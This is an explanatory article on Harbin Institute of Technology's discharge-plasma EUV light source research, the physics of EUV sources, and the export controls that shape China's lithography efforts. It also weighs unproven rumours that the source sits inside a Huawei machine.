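# Harbin Institute of Technology's EUV light source and what it means for chip export controls

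## How is EUV light made, and why can China not buy the machines?

Since 2008, a group of physicists at the Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT), a university in north-eastern China, has worked on sources of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. This very short-wavelength light prints the finest layers of advanced chips. In January 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that an HIT team had won a provincial prize for an EUV source. Later reports linked the work to a lithography machine that the Chinese electronics company Huawei was reportedly testing. The news drew attention because China cannot buy EUV machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker, and the Dutch government does not let it ship them to Chinese customers.

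Lithography prints circuit patterns on a silicon wafer by projecting light through or off a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest pattern one exposure can print depends mainly on the light's wavelength. The smallest half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) is k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k is a process factor that cannot go below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm) and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nm. ASML's standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, for a limit of about 10 nm.

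Chipmakers have gone below the DUV limit by multi-patterning, printing one fine layer in several coarser exposures. Each extra exposure takes more machine time. *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) credits double and quadruple patterning with keeping chips shrinking while EUV was late.

### Mirrors, vacuum and the need for power

EUV machines cannot use lenses, because every solid strongly absorbs light below about 100 nm, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2018) explain in *13.5 nm Extreme Ultraviolet Light Source Based on Discharge Produced Xe Plasma*, HIT's description of its own prototype. The machines instead steer the light with mirrors made of alternating thin layers of molybdenum and silicon. These mirrors reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths, and reflect best near 13.5 nm, so the industry counts only light in a band 0.27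 nm wide (2% of the wavelength) centred on 13.5 nm. Gases also absorb EUV, so the light can travel only through a high vacuum or a thin, very pure gas, as Mizoguchi (2025) notes in *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source*.

Even the best mirrors lose almost a third of the light at each bounce. With 70% reflectivity, ten reflections leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of the light. Small differences compound, so Fomenkov and colleagues, who assume 67%, arrive at about 2%, and Mizoguchi, with eleven mirrors at 68%, gets 1.4%. Better coatings have not solved the problem, since *Enhanced Extreme Ultraviolet Emission from Laser-heated Blow-Off Tin Plasmas* (2026) still gives a range of 68–70%, so the remedy is a stronger source.

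Engineers compare EUV sources by their power at the intermediate focus, where a collector mirror focuses the light through a small opening into the rest of the machine. Fomenkov and colleagues, who worked at ASML's light-source subsidiary Cymer in San Diego, calculate that a machine exposing 100 wafers an hour needs more than 200 W there. About 0.55 W of that reaches the wafer, so some light is lost in places other than the mirrors. A DUV machine exposes 200 wafers an hour with a 90 W laser.

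Power figures measured anywhere other than intermediate focus can be very misleading. The German company XTREME Technologies built a commercial source in 2003 that gave 35 W, measured as the light leaving the plasma over a half-sphere. Zhao and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of that light could be collected, which would give 3.5 W at intermediate focus. HIT's 2018 prototype reached an estimated 0.1 W.

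### Three ways to heat a plasma

EUV sources make 13.5 nm light with a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have each lost ten or more electrons. No lamp emits enough light at this wavelength, and no laser produces it directly at useful power. The three kinds of source differ in how they put energy into the plasma.

**Laser-produced plasma (LPP)** is the method ASML's production machines use. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, 20 to 30 micrometres across, through a vacuum chamber at about 50,000 a second. A weak laser pulse first flattens each droplet into a wider, thinner target. The main pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser with a wavelength of 10.6 micrometres, then vaporises the tin and heats it to about 300,000 K. Tin atoms that have lost 11 to 15 electrons (Sn¹¹⁺ to Sn¹⁵⁺) emit most of the useful light, according to *Characterization of plasmas driven by laser wavelengths in the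 1.064-10.6 μm range* (2022). A curved mirror behind the plasma collects this light. A flow of hydrogen slows the flying tin and cleans the mirror by turning tin deposits into a gas, stannane.

The weak first pulse made the method viable. The droplet is much smaller than the main laser beam, so without the first pulse most of the beam misses. Fomenkov and colleagues report that Cymer's development source turned about 1% of its laser energy into EUV light without the first pulse and about 2.5% with it. Later versions passed 5%.

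**Discharge-produced plasma (DPP)** uses an electric current instead of a large laser. A power supply drives thousands to tens of thousands of amperes through a gas for a few hundred billionths of a second. The current's magnetic field squeezes the gas towards the axis, an effect known as a Z-pinch. The particles collide, heat up and knock electrons off one another until the ions emit EUV light. HIT's 2018 source works this way, with xenon in a ceramic tube.

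Xenon suits a discharge because it is already a gas, so there is nothing to melt or vaporise. But it emits poorly at 13.5 nm. Only one of its ions, Xe¹⁰⁺, contributes at that wavelength, and the plasma must stay within a narrow temperature range to form that ion without stripping it further. In tin, several neighbouring ions emit in the same narrow band, so a larger share of the plasma produces useful light at any moment. *UTA versus line emission for EUVL* reports best early xenon results of 1.2% for a laser-heated target and 0.8% for a discharge, when the industry wanted 3%. Zhao and colleagues describe xenon as the fuel for cheap, simple sources of small or medium power, good for inspecting masks, mirrors and coatings, and tin as the fuel for lithography machines.

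**Laser-induced discharge plasma (LDP)** sources make EUV light by passing an electric current through tin vapour. Apetz (2012), in *Progress on Laser Assisted Discharge Produced Plasma (LDP) EUV Light Source Technology*, described XTREME's design to an industry meeting. Two metal wheels turn in baths of liquid tin and pick up a thin film, and a small laser vaporises a spot of it. The vapour closes the circuit between the wheels, and a bank of capacitors discharges through it, heating it with the current. Wang, Wang and Zuo (2021), in *Characteristics of laser induced discharge tin plasma and its extreme ultraviolet radiation*, tested a small laboratory version. They recorded no EUV spectrum with the laser alone, and a strong peak between 13 and 14 nm appeared only once the voltage across the gap passed 7,000 volts.

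Laboratory discharge sources (LDP) turn about the same share of their electricity into EUV light as LPP does, so the case against them has to rest on something other than energy. LPP has a much higher conversion efficiency, the share of the energy put into the plasma that comes out as usable 13.5 nm light. It reaches 5% or more, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.15% for LDP, and a simulation in *Laser-Induced Discharge Plasma Extreme Ultraviolet Source* (Wang, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) gave at most 0.23%. But these figures are based on different inputs. For LPP the input is laser light, and for LDP it is the laser energy plus the electricity stored in the capacitors. Mizoguchi puts the output of ASML's drive laser at 40 to 50 kW and its electrical input at more than 1 MW. At that laser efficiency, LPP turns roughly 0.2% of its electricity into EUV light at the plasma, which is close to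 the LDP figures, although those leave out the losses in charging the capacitors.

### What limits a discharge source

The main problem with a discharge source is its electrodes. In an LPP source, the plasma forms centimetres from any solid part. In a discharge source, it forms between the metal electrodes that carry the current, which get hot and wear away. Zhao and colleagues found that the light from their xenon plasma rose in step with the current, but so did the erosion of the tube and electrodes. More current also left more heat in the electrodes, which is very hard to remove at a thousand or more pulses a second, so they settled for a moderate current in their prototype. The rotating wheels of an LDP source ease the problem because each pulse strikes fresh tin on a surface that then turns away to cool.

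Much of the eroded material also travels toward the collector mirror. Discharge sources use thin metal foils to trap it on the way, but the foils also block some of the light.

The size of the plasma also limits how much light a lithography machine can use. The machine can accept light only from a small source, or from a larger one over a narrower range of angles. Fomenkov and colleagues put the limit at 1 to 3.3 mm² steradian for the area of the plasma multiplied by the solid angle over which the collector gathers its light. At the upper limit, the machine can use light from a 3 mm² plasma over about one steradian, roughly a sixth of a half-sphere. The rest is wasted, however strong the discharge. An earlier HIT study, *Influence of plasma size on discharge extreme ultraviolet source*, put the best length for the group's xenon column at 3 to 6 mm, since a longer column emits more light but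 makes too large a spot. Wang and colleagues name the large plasma as the main weakness of their tin discharge.

None of this proves that discharge sources cannot reach production power. Apetz argued in 2012 that LDP would scale past 250 W, based on results from separate experiments. A test stand produced pulses of sufficient energy, and plasma formed properly in pairs of pulses ten millionths of a second apart, equivalent to 100,000 pulses a second. But the paired pulses were low-energy, so they showed that the tin and the plasma recover quickly enough while putting hardly any heat into the wheels. A convincing test would have run full-energy pulses at the full rate for hours.

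### How ASML came to use lasers

ASML's first full-field EUV machine, the alpha demo tool of 2006, used a discharge source designed for about 10 W, according to Mizoguchi. Accounts of what came next, including HIT's, are often oversimplified. Zhao and colleagues write that the first-generation NXE:3100 mainly used LDP and at first had only 4 to 5 W at intermediate focus, while the second-generation NXE:3300 mainly used LPP and reached 210 W.

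The first half of that is wrong. Mizoguchi counts six NXE:3100 machines, five with laser sources from Cymer and one with a discharge source from XTREME. The XTREME machine was at imec, a Belgian research institute, and Electronics Online's *New scanner produces wafers* (2011) described it as probably the only one of its kind. The HIT paper takes its 4 to 5 W figure from a 2012 paper by imec researchers, which may be why it treats imec's machine as typical. The 210 W figure is a real measurement, but it came from a one-hour run on a modified source. Customers' NXE:3300 sources were producing 80 W and later 100 W.

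The power figures from those years are hard to compare, because each company chose its own conditions.

| Date | Source | Power | Conditions | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | XTREME, LDP | 30 W | Continuous running | Apetz |
| October 2011 | Cymer, LPP | 19 W | Running 90% of the time | Fomenkov, La Fontaine and colleagues |
| October 2012 | XTREME, LDP | 74 W | Short bursts | Apetz |
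| 2013 | Cymer, LPP | 50 W | Steady dose, development system | Fomenkov and colleagues |
| Early 2016 | Cymer, LPP | 210 W | Steady dose for one hour | Fomenkov and colleagues |

By 2012, discharge sources had fallen behind on reliability, though not clearly on power. Even XTREME's Apetz called the early availability of the imec source "very disappointing". A redesign later raised its uptime above 90% in good weeks, with a 13-week average of just over 75%. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives two reasons for choosing LPP: less downtime for maintenance and more room to raise the power. The second reason has held up well. ASML reached 250 W in 2018, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and demonstrated 1,000 W in April 2025, though it expects a commercial version to take some time.

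ASML bought Cymer in 2013. Around the same time, XTREME's Japanese owner, Ushio, turned its LDP source towards mask inspection, where a small, bright source is more useful than a powerful one. Ushio finally found a buyer there, "in the mask shops, not the fab", as van Gerven wrote in *Ushio sells its first EUV light source*.

Japan's laser-based effort went further but still failed commercially. Mizoguchi recounts that Gigaphoton, a subsidiary of the machinery maker Komatsu, got an LPP source to 330 W. By then Japan's lithography companies had given up on EUV machines and ASML owned Cymer, so Gigaphoton had nobody to sell to. It closed the development site in 2022.

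### The export controls

ASML is the only remaining maker of EUV machines, so the Dutch government decides who can buy one through its export licences. It granted ASML a licence to ship a machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, but let it lapse in 2019 after pressure from the United States. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026) links the restrictions directly to China's efforts to develop its own.

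Later rules mostly extend the controls to older machines and to parts. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its first broad controls on chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022, including limits on supplying Chinese companies that build such equipment. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) widened them a year later and took effect on 17 November 2023. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the additions included machines for applying and developing the light-sensitive coatings used in EUV lithography.

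The 2023 rule also extended the reach of US law abroad. Ordinarily a foreign-made product falls under US export law only if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. For certain lithography machines and their specially designed parts, the rule cut that share to zero, so a single American component is enough. The zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country controls the same item itself, according to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*. These machines are DUV scanners of the kind Chinese chipmakers use for multi-patterning; China already could not buy EUV machines.

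In December 2024 the Bureau added 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the controls, and put 140 more organisations on its Entity List. The Dutch government began requiring licences for advanced DUV machines in 2023. In January 2025 it announced that it would extend the requirement to more measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April.

The Bureau added HIT to the Entity List in June 2020, citing the risk that it would obtain American goods for military use. Nobody may send goods covered by US export law to a foreign organisation on the list without a licence. When Zhao and colleagues measured their xenon plasma for the 2018 paper, they used a fast photodiode from IRD and a spectrometer from McPherson, both American companies. Sending HIT a replacement for either from the United States now requires a licence.

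## What did HIT build, and what was the prize for?

HIT won the prize in a contest for turning research into products. Published coverage of the prize includes no power measurement. The team's 2018 paper reports one for a xenon source, which was about 2,000 times too weak for a production lithography machine.

A project led by HIT professor Zhao Yongpeng won first prize on 30 December 2024 at what the South China Morning Post called the "Harbin Provincial Innovation Achievement Transformation Competition". The name is slightly garbled, since Harbin is a city in Heilongjiang province. "Achievement transformation" is a literal translation of the usual Chinese term for commercialising research. The entrants were employees of universities and research institutes.

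The newspaper published Zhang Tong's story, *How China's award-winning EUV breakthrough sidesteps US chip ban*, in January 2025. Its only material from HIT is a few lines from the institute's website. HIT called the project a "discharge plasma extreme ultraviolet lithography light source" and credited it with "high energy conversion efficiency, low cost, compact size and relatively low technical difficulty". HIT added that the source emits at 13.5 nm, "meeting the urgent demand for EUV light sources in the photolithography market". Zhao declined an interview. The story has no figures for power, efficiency or running hours. Laboratories were already getting 13.5 nm light from xenon discharges in the 1990s, so the wavelength alone is not a breakthrough.

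Zhang Tong was fairly careful about the prize, writing only that it "suggests that his team may have made new progress". The story is less convincing when it presents the method as completely different from Western ones. It describes a laser-and-discharge method that XTREME developed in Germany and that an early ASML machine used.

On a defence forum, tphuang argued in *Chinese semiconductor thread II* that a source good enough to win the award must already have run in a prototype lithography machine, but nothing in HIT's quoted words supports this. TrendForce (2025), in an article about the rumoured Huawei machine, mistook the contest for the developer and credited the source to "a research team from Harbin Provincial Innovation".

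### The 2018 xenon source

Zhao's group had been making soft X-ray lasers by driving large currents through argon in thin tubes, and in 2008 it began adapting the technique to xenon to produce EUV light. The group wanted a small or medium-power source for inspecting optics and masks. China's national programme for chipmaking equipment funded part of the work, and Zhao and colleagues described the results in a 2018 paper.

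The source makes EUV light with an electrical discharge instead of a laser. Xenon flows into a ceramic tube a few millimetres wide, and a weak electrical pulse of tens of amperes turns it into a thin, cool plasma. A few microseconds later, the main pulse sends more than 10,000 amperes through the tube. The current's magnetic field squeezes the plasma, an effect called a Z-pinch, until it is hot enough to emit EUV light. Xenon gas is an insulator, so without the weak pulse, the main pulse could break through it only when the tube held more xenon than the team wanted, and the current varied from one shot to the next.

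Most of the team's experiments were about getting the temperature right. Xenon atoms must lose ten electrons to produce 13.5 nm light. They lose only eight or nine if the squeeze is too gentle, and eleven if it is too violent. More current makes the squeeze more violent, while more gas or a wider tube makes it gentler. With a current of 30,000 amperes and a tube 5 mm wide, the light was strongest at a flow of 0.4 cubic centimetres of xenon a minute. At 20,000 amperes, a 5 mm tube gave more light than a 3 mm tube, and the wider tube's walls also wear more slowly.

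A fast detector showed that one current pulse could produce three flashes, at 84, 114 and 142 nanoseconds. The team calculated how the plasma's radius changed over the same period and found three moments of greatest compression, which matched the flashes. So the plasma repeatedly collapsed and sprang back while the current was still flowing.

The team also tried to increase the light output. Raising the current from 16,000 to 30,000 amperes multiplied the output by about 2.7. Adding eight parts of helium to one part of xenon roughly doubled the output. Helium atoms quickly lose both electrons, which then collide with the xenon ions and make more of them emit. Adding argon hardly changed the output but made the discharge steadier.

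The prototype used these results and ran at up to 1,000 pulses a second. Its main pulse carried 10,000 to 20,000 amperes and lasted 120 nanoseconds. The tube was 6 mm long and 5 mm wide and sat between water-cooled electrodes.

To see how much debris the discharge threw off, the team put silicon wafers in the vacuum chamber and fired 1,500 pulses, which would take a second and a half at the prototype's full rate. The pulses left a deposit they could analyse, mostly aluminium and oxygen from the worn tube and electrodes. To protect against the debris, the team added a gas jet that pushes it sideways onto a stack of ten metal foils, aligned with the light so that they block little of it.

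The collector sits behind the foils and consists of ten curved mirrors nested inside one another. Light strikes each mirror at a shallow angle, so a plain metal surface can reflect EUV without the molybdenum-silicon coating that steeper angles need. The team designed the manufacturing process around the precision machining available in China. They turned the mirrors from aluminium alloy on a lathe, plated them with nickel-phosphorus and polished them by hand, which reduced the roughness from 7 nm to 4.1 nm. That is still almost a third of the wavelength, although roughness does less harm at shallow angles.

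### How far 0.1 W is from 200 W

A German energy meter measured 1.28 millijoules of EUV light per pulse over a half-sphere. At 1,000 pulses a second, with helium added, the prototype produced about 1.4 W over the half-sphere, stable to within 26%. The team estimated the power at intermediate focus at about 0.1 W but did not measure it. On that estimate, the foils and mirrors delivered about 7% of the light to that point.

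At 1,000 pulses a second, 1.28 millijoules per pulse would already give 1.28 W, so helium seems to have added only about a tenth to the power at full speed, although it had doubled the light in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used a narrower tube and a higher current, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the main current fell at high pulse rates, a fault Zhao and colleagues report. They also list unstable gas breakdown and short-lived electronic components as unsolved problems.

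1.4 W was modest even for a xenon source. Zhao and colleagues cite an American group that reached the same average power in 1999 with only 100 pulses a second, though over a slightly wider band of wavelengths. They also cite a commercial source from Energetiq that emits more than 10 W over a half-sphere.

For lithography, the team compares its source with the 200 W needed to process 100 wafers an hour, which is 2,000 times the prototype's estimated 0.1 W. Part of the gap is due to pulse rate, since ASML's sources fire about 50,000 times a second, 50 times as often as the prototype. Matching that rate without losing any light per pulse would give HIT 5 W, and each pulse would still need to deliver 40 times as much light. In the experiments, nearly doubling the current gave less than a threefold gain, and the 1.4 W figure already includes the effect of adding helium.

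Six years passed between the paper and the prize, so the team may have a much stronger source by now. XTREME, a company that built sources for sale, gives some idea of the pace to expect. Its xenon source of 2003 would have given about 3.5 W at intermediate focus, and in 2011 its tin source ran continuously at 30 W, about nine times as much.

The word "lithography" in the project's title is weak evidence of such progress, because the group has long used the word loosely. In the 2018 paper, Zhao and colleagues list ten of their own patent filings from 2012 to 2016. Seven have "EUV lithography light source" in their Chinese titles and only two mention inspection, yet the resulting prototype was for inspection.

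### Lenses made of pinholes

Some of the group's recent papers are about focusing EUV light. According to the South China Morning Post, the group made progress on this in January 2024 with Zhang Junyong's team at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. The newspaper probably meant *Free light-shape focusing in extreme-ultraviolet radiation with self-evolutionary photon sieves* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which came out that month and lists both men as authors.

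A photon sieve is a plate with many tiny holes. Light spreads out as it passes through each hole, and the designer places the holes so that the waves reinforce one another at a chosen point. The plate can therefore focus light that a glass lens would absorb.

The same collaboration then produced two more papers. In *Producing focused extreme ultraviolet vortex with Fermat-spiral photon sieves*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) arranged the holes in a spiral and focused the light into a vortex, a beam whose wavefront twists like a corkscrew. The other paper appeared in *Optica* in 2025. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' notice of it, *Research Progress at Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics on Anisotropic* (2025), describes a sieve that splits one beam into a three-dimensional pattern of focal spots. The researchers recorded the spots in a layer of acrylic and read them with an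 atomic force microscope.

Both experiments used light at 46.9 nm, the wavelength of the argon discharge laser, which was the group's original speciality. This light counts as extreme ultraviolet, but its wavelength is about three and a half times the 13.5 nm used by EUV lithography machines, whose mirrors would not reflect it properly. The proposed uses are in imaging and measurement. Better focusing at 46.9 nm does not raise the power of a 13.5 nm source.

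### Xenon or tin?

The newspaper and the 2018 paper describe different machines. The newspaper says Zhao's team uses laser-induced discharge plasma (LDP) with tin as the fuel, but the 2018 prototype used neither tin nor a laser. The newspaper does not attribute its description to HIT, Zhao or any paper, and HIT's own phrase, "discharge plasma", fits both designs.

Asia Times, citing Chinese media, gave a third version, in which Zhao's team uses solid-state lasers to heat and vaporise tin droplets. If no discharge is involved, that would be a laser-produced plasma (LPP) source like ASML's, though with a different kind of laser. This account is hard to reconcile with HIT's description of a discharge source.

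HIT's list of advantages also does not show whether its source uses tin or xenon. The list includes high efficiency, which Zhao and colleagues attributed to tin in 2018, and low cost and simplicity, which they attributed to xenon. It could describe a tin discharge source if HIT was comparing it with ASML's far more complex laser system, or an improved xenon source if HIT overstated its efficiency.

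A move to tin would have been natural for HIT, which had worked on the method a decade before the prize. One of its students, Li Xiaoqiang, wrote a dissertation in 2014 on 13.5 nm light from laser-assisted tin discharges. A 2019 paper on the timing of a laser-triggered tin discharge has a Q. Xu as first author, possibly the Xu Qiang who co-wrote the 2018 xenon paper. The newspaper's description may therefore be right, but none of these accounts establishes which fuel the prize-winning source uses. If it is tin, the 2018 measurements are a poor guide to its performance.

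### What a tin discharge has achieved elsewhere in China

The newspaper also mentions a team in Guangdong, in southern China, whose work is a better comparison for a tin source. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2024) fired a carbon dioxide laser once a second at a rotating tin disc, with a steel electrode 8 mm away. They recorded the spectrum with the laser alone and then with 7,000 and 15,000 volts across the gap. The useful light was hardly stronger at 7,000 volts than with the laser alone, but much stronger at 15,000 volts.

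The energies below come from the researchers' computer simulation of the same apparatus. They did not measure the total energy of the light, but they found the simulation's results consistent with the spectra. Spectral purity is the share of the emitted light that falls in the useful band.

| Simulated case | Energy put in | Useful EUV light | Conversion efficiency | Spectral purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
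| Laser alone | 0.145 J | 3.2 mJ | 2.21% | 9.21% |
| Discharge at 7,000 volts | 6.48 J | 3.5 mJ | 0.054% | 0.42% |
| Discharge at 15,000 volts | 28.1 J | 65.0 mJ | 0.23% | 1.69% |

The 15,000-volt discharge took almost 200 times as much energy as the laser alone and gave 20 times as much useful light. This comparison makes the laser look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the electricity needed to run it. Even so, 0.23% is modest given HIT's claim of high conversion efficiency. Wang, Xuan and colleagues say the advantage of a discharge is that raising the voltage is an easy way to get more light from each pulse.

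The simulation also allows a rough estimate of what a 200 W tin source would need. If each pulse produced 65 millijoules and 7% of that reached the intermediate focus, the same share as in HIT's prototype, the source would have to fire about 44,000 times a second. The discharge would consume about 1.2 MW, roughly what ASML's drive laser draws from the grid. Much of that power would become heat in and around the electrodes.

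The 7% is probably too high as well. In the simulation, the discharge plasma was much larger and dimmer than the laser plasma, so a collector could use less of its light. The cool outer tin also absorbed some of the light from the hot centre. Wang, Xuan and colleagues next planned to shrink the plasma and make the current rise faster. They too had mask inspection in mind.

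## Is HIT's source inside a Huawei machine?

No public evidence shows that HIT's source is inside a Huawei machine. The idea goes back to two posts on the social network X in March 2025 about a machine at Huawei that supposedly used laser-induced discharge plasma (LDP). Technology sites then reported the rumour alongside news of HIT's prize. A much better-sourced Reuters investigation later described an EUV prototype and said Huawei had a coordinating role, but it named other institutes and did not mention HIT.

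### The photograph on X

On 7 March 2025 an account called zephyr_z9 posted a photograph of a Chinese machine with "EUV" written on its side, and another account, Ma_WuKong, shared it the next day. All About Industries quotes one of the accounts as writing that a Chinese EUV machine using LDP was being tested at Huawei's site in Dongguan, in southern China, with trial production to start in the third quarter of 2025 and mass production in 2026. Clarke noted in *China-developed EUV lithography could trial in 2025* that neither account gave a source. He gives the second quarter as the start of trial production, while most outlets say the third.

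According to Clarke's translation of the label, the photograph shows an interferometer from the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics for assembling and aligning the objective of an EUV machine. It does not show a lithography machine. The objective is the set of mirrors that projects the pattern onto the wafer. An interferometer measures such mirrors by reflecting part of a light beam off them and combining it with the rest of the beam. The resulting bright and dark bands reveal errors much smaller than the wavelength. Visible laser light is enough for many of these measurements, so the instrument need not contain an EUV source.

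heise online's *Lithography systems* also concluded that the box was supporting equipment, which would explain why it looked only about half the size of ASML's machines. If the picture is genuine, it is evidence of Chinese work on EUV optics. Nothing in the translated label mentions Huawei, HIT or a light source.

heise online recalls a similar mistake from autumn 2024, when people thought China had built a DUV machine for 8 nm chips. The government documents behind that story described a machine for 65 nm chips with an "overlay" of 8 nm. Overlay is how accurately a machine lines up one layer with the next, and someone had apparently mistaken it for the size of the features.

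### How HIT became part of the story

TechPowerUp (2025), a computer hardware site, published the rumour as fact on 8 March. In *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble*, its news editor, AleksandarK, raised questions about the machine's resolution and throughput, but not about whether it existed.

The TechPowerUp story does not mention HIT, but it lists four advantages of the Huawei machine's light source over ASML's: a simpler design, a smaller footprint, better energy efficiency and possibly lower cost. HIT had claimed the same four for its own source when it won the prize. These are common arguments for discharge sources, so the match may be a coincidence. The rumour's technical details may also have come from January's coverage of the prize, in which case the mention of LDP is not evidence of what Huawei was testing.

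Two days later TrendForce's *China’s Homegrown EUV Machines Rumored for Q3 Trial Production* (2025) combined the two stories, describing the rumoured machine, then the prize-winning source, and then writing that the machine used LDP "as well". Sohail's *China’s In-House EUV Machines Reportedly Entering Trial Production In Q3 2025* moved directly from the prize-winning source to "the new system" at Huawei. It also credited the source to "Harbin Provincial Innovation", the same mistake TrendForce had made, so Sohail probably took it from there. A reader of either article could easily conclude that HIT supplied Huawei, though neither says so.

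Later articles repeated earlier ones and added no new evidence. Li's *China's EUV breakthrough*, in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES, cites Wccftech, which published Sohail's article, and another technology site. PhoneArena's *Huawei's EUV substitute could change the balance of power* goes further and says Huawei had already produced 13.5 nm light. It attributes its description of the method to "reports out of China", but the wording is identical to TechPowerUp's.

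Even if Huawei was testing an LDP source, it would not necessarily be HIT's. XTREME was building such sources more than a decade earlier, and the team in Guangdong, the province that includes Dongguan, has its own laboratory version.

*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese universities, companies and local governments exaggerate their progress because good news brings recognition and funding. That incentive may have influenced how HIT described its source. It does not explain the Huawei link, because HIT did not claim one in its quoted statement and technology sites outside mainland China largely made that connection.

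### The direct claim about HIT

Asia Times reports that some Chinese media claimed in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan. They said HIT was responsible for the light source, the Changchun institute for the optics, and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) for assembly. Huawei and SiCarrier, a state-backed equipment company in Shenzhen, were reportedly coordinating more than 3,000 researchers. Asia Times does not name the outlets or say where they got the information.

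The division of labour is plausible, since HIT works on EUV sources, the Changchun institute works on optics, and SMEE is China's leading maker of lithography machines. But this is weak evidence, because anyone familiar with the Chinese industry could have guessed the same arrangement. SMEE would also have been attempting a far more difficult machine than any it sold. According to CSIS, it sold only older lithography machines and some DUV ones, and had only 4% of the world market even in its strongest category.

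Asia Times, again citing Chinese media, also describes two teams developing EUV sources in parallel. Zhao Yongpeng leads the HIT team. Lin Nan, who leads the other, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, then joined the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics and moved to Beihang University in October 2025. Both teams reportedly use solid-state lasers to vaporise tin, but Zhao's team then adds a discharge, while Lin's uses only the laser.

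Online versions of the rumour have since mixed up the two. Some, still circulating in early 2026, say HIT's source in the Dongguan machine has a conversion efficiency of 3.42%. That figure comes from a March 2025 paper by Lin's team about a laboratory experiment that used a laser and tin but no discharge.

Chinese media also put the output of HIT's source at around 100 W, against nearly 600 W for ASML's. An output of 100 W would be about a thousand times the estimated power of HIT's 2018 prototype. Asia Times does not say who measured the output or whether the figure applies at intermediate focus. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, a newsletter from the analysis firm TechInsights, described China's LDP source as 15-year-old Western technology with a twentieth of the power, and "little more than a lightbulb" compared with a complete lithography machine. If he was comparing it with ASML's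 600 W, that would be about 30 W. Neither figure comes with a published measurement.

### The prototype in Shenzhen

The best evidence that Huawei is involved in EUV lithography comes from Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025). Two people familiar with the project told Reuters that a team including former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when the article was published. The government wanted it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

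The same two people and a third said Huawei coordinates a network of companies and state institutes involving thousands of engineers. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to Reuters. Asia Times notes that two days after the story appeared, the *Global Times*, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked its use of unnamed sources but did not deny that the laboratory exists.

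Reuters names two research institutes, one in Changchun and one in Shanghai. A source told Reuters that the Changchun institute had worked out how to feed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which allowed the machine to start operating. At the Shanghai institute, Lin's team had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Reuters describes Lin as one of the experts China recruited from abroad but doesn't say he works on the prototype. Asia Times found no public evidence that he had moved to Shenzhen or was formally connected with Huawei's project.

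The Reuters story does not mention HIT, but that is only weak evidence against its involvement. Reuters did not publish a list of participants, and its sources said that Huawei keeps its teams isolated from one another, so the sources may not have known who supplied every part.

The type of light source would be a better clue, but Reuters does not clearly identify it. One passage says that "the machines" fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, but it comes just after a discussion of ASML's mirror supplier, Zeiss, and appears to describe ASML's machines. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* nevertheless says that the prototype uses ASML's laser method. Tom's Hardware Italia (2025) attributes this to Reuters' sources and adds that the prototype does not use HIT's discharge method, but nobody Reuters quotes makes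 either claim.

The machine seems more likely to use a laser-produced plasma (LPP) source than a discharge source, though the public evidence is inconclusive. Former ASML engineers copying ASML's machines would naturally start with the LPP source they knew, and Reuters says the team also salvaged parts from older ASML equipment. But ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and its older DUV machines have no plasma source to copy, so the team had to build an EUV source or find parts for one elsewhere. Tom's Hardware repeats a rumour that China intercepted one of ASML's sources in transit, noted the part numbers and bought matching parts, but doesn't say where the rumour came from.

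The March rumour and the Reuters story both involve Huawei and a machine under test in early 2025, and they place it in neighbouring cities, Dongguan and Shenzhen. Reuters also later credited the institute named on the photographed label with work on the prototype's optics. The people behind the X posts may therefore have picked up real information about the project, but none of the overlap concerns LDP or HIT.

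### What happened to the production dates

The rumour's first date, the third quarter of 2025, was wrong. In December 2025, Reuters' sources said that the prototype had still not made a working chip. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described an EUV prototype that had made no chips.

van Gerven (2025), in *The irresistible whispers about China’s semiconductor progress*, had called the schedule highly unlikely less than two weeks after the posts. He argued that no Chinese company was known to have mastered even basic 193 nm machines, let alone the immersion version, and both are much simpler than EUV. His forecast has held up better than his reason for it. By July 2026, according to RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company citing The Information, Chinese manufacturers had begun producing immersion DUV machines. Their EUV machines were still prototypes.

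Richard Yu, who chairs Huawei's consumer business, has since discussed EUV in public. He took questions from international journalists on 29 September 2026, and Huawei posted a summary on X a week later. According to 凤凰网's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026), a Chinese news report based on that summary, Yu said China is developing EUV machines but still relies on DUV for now.

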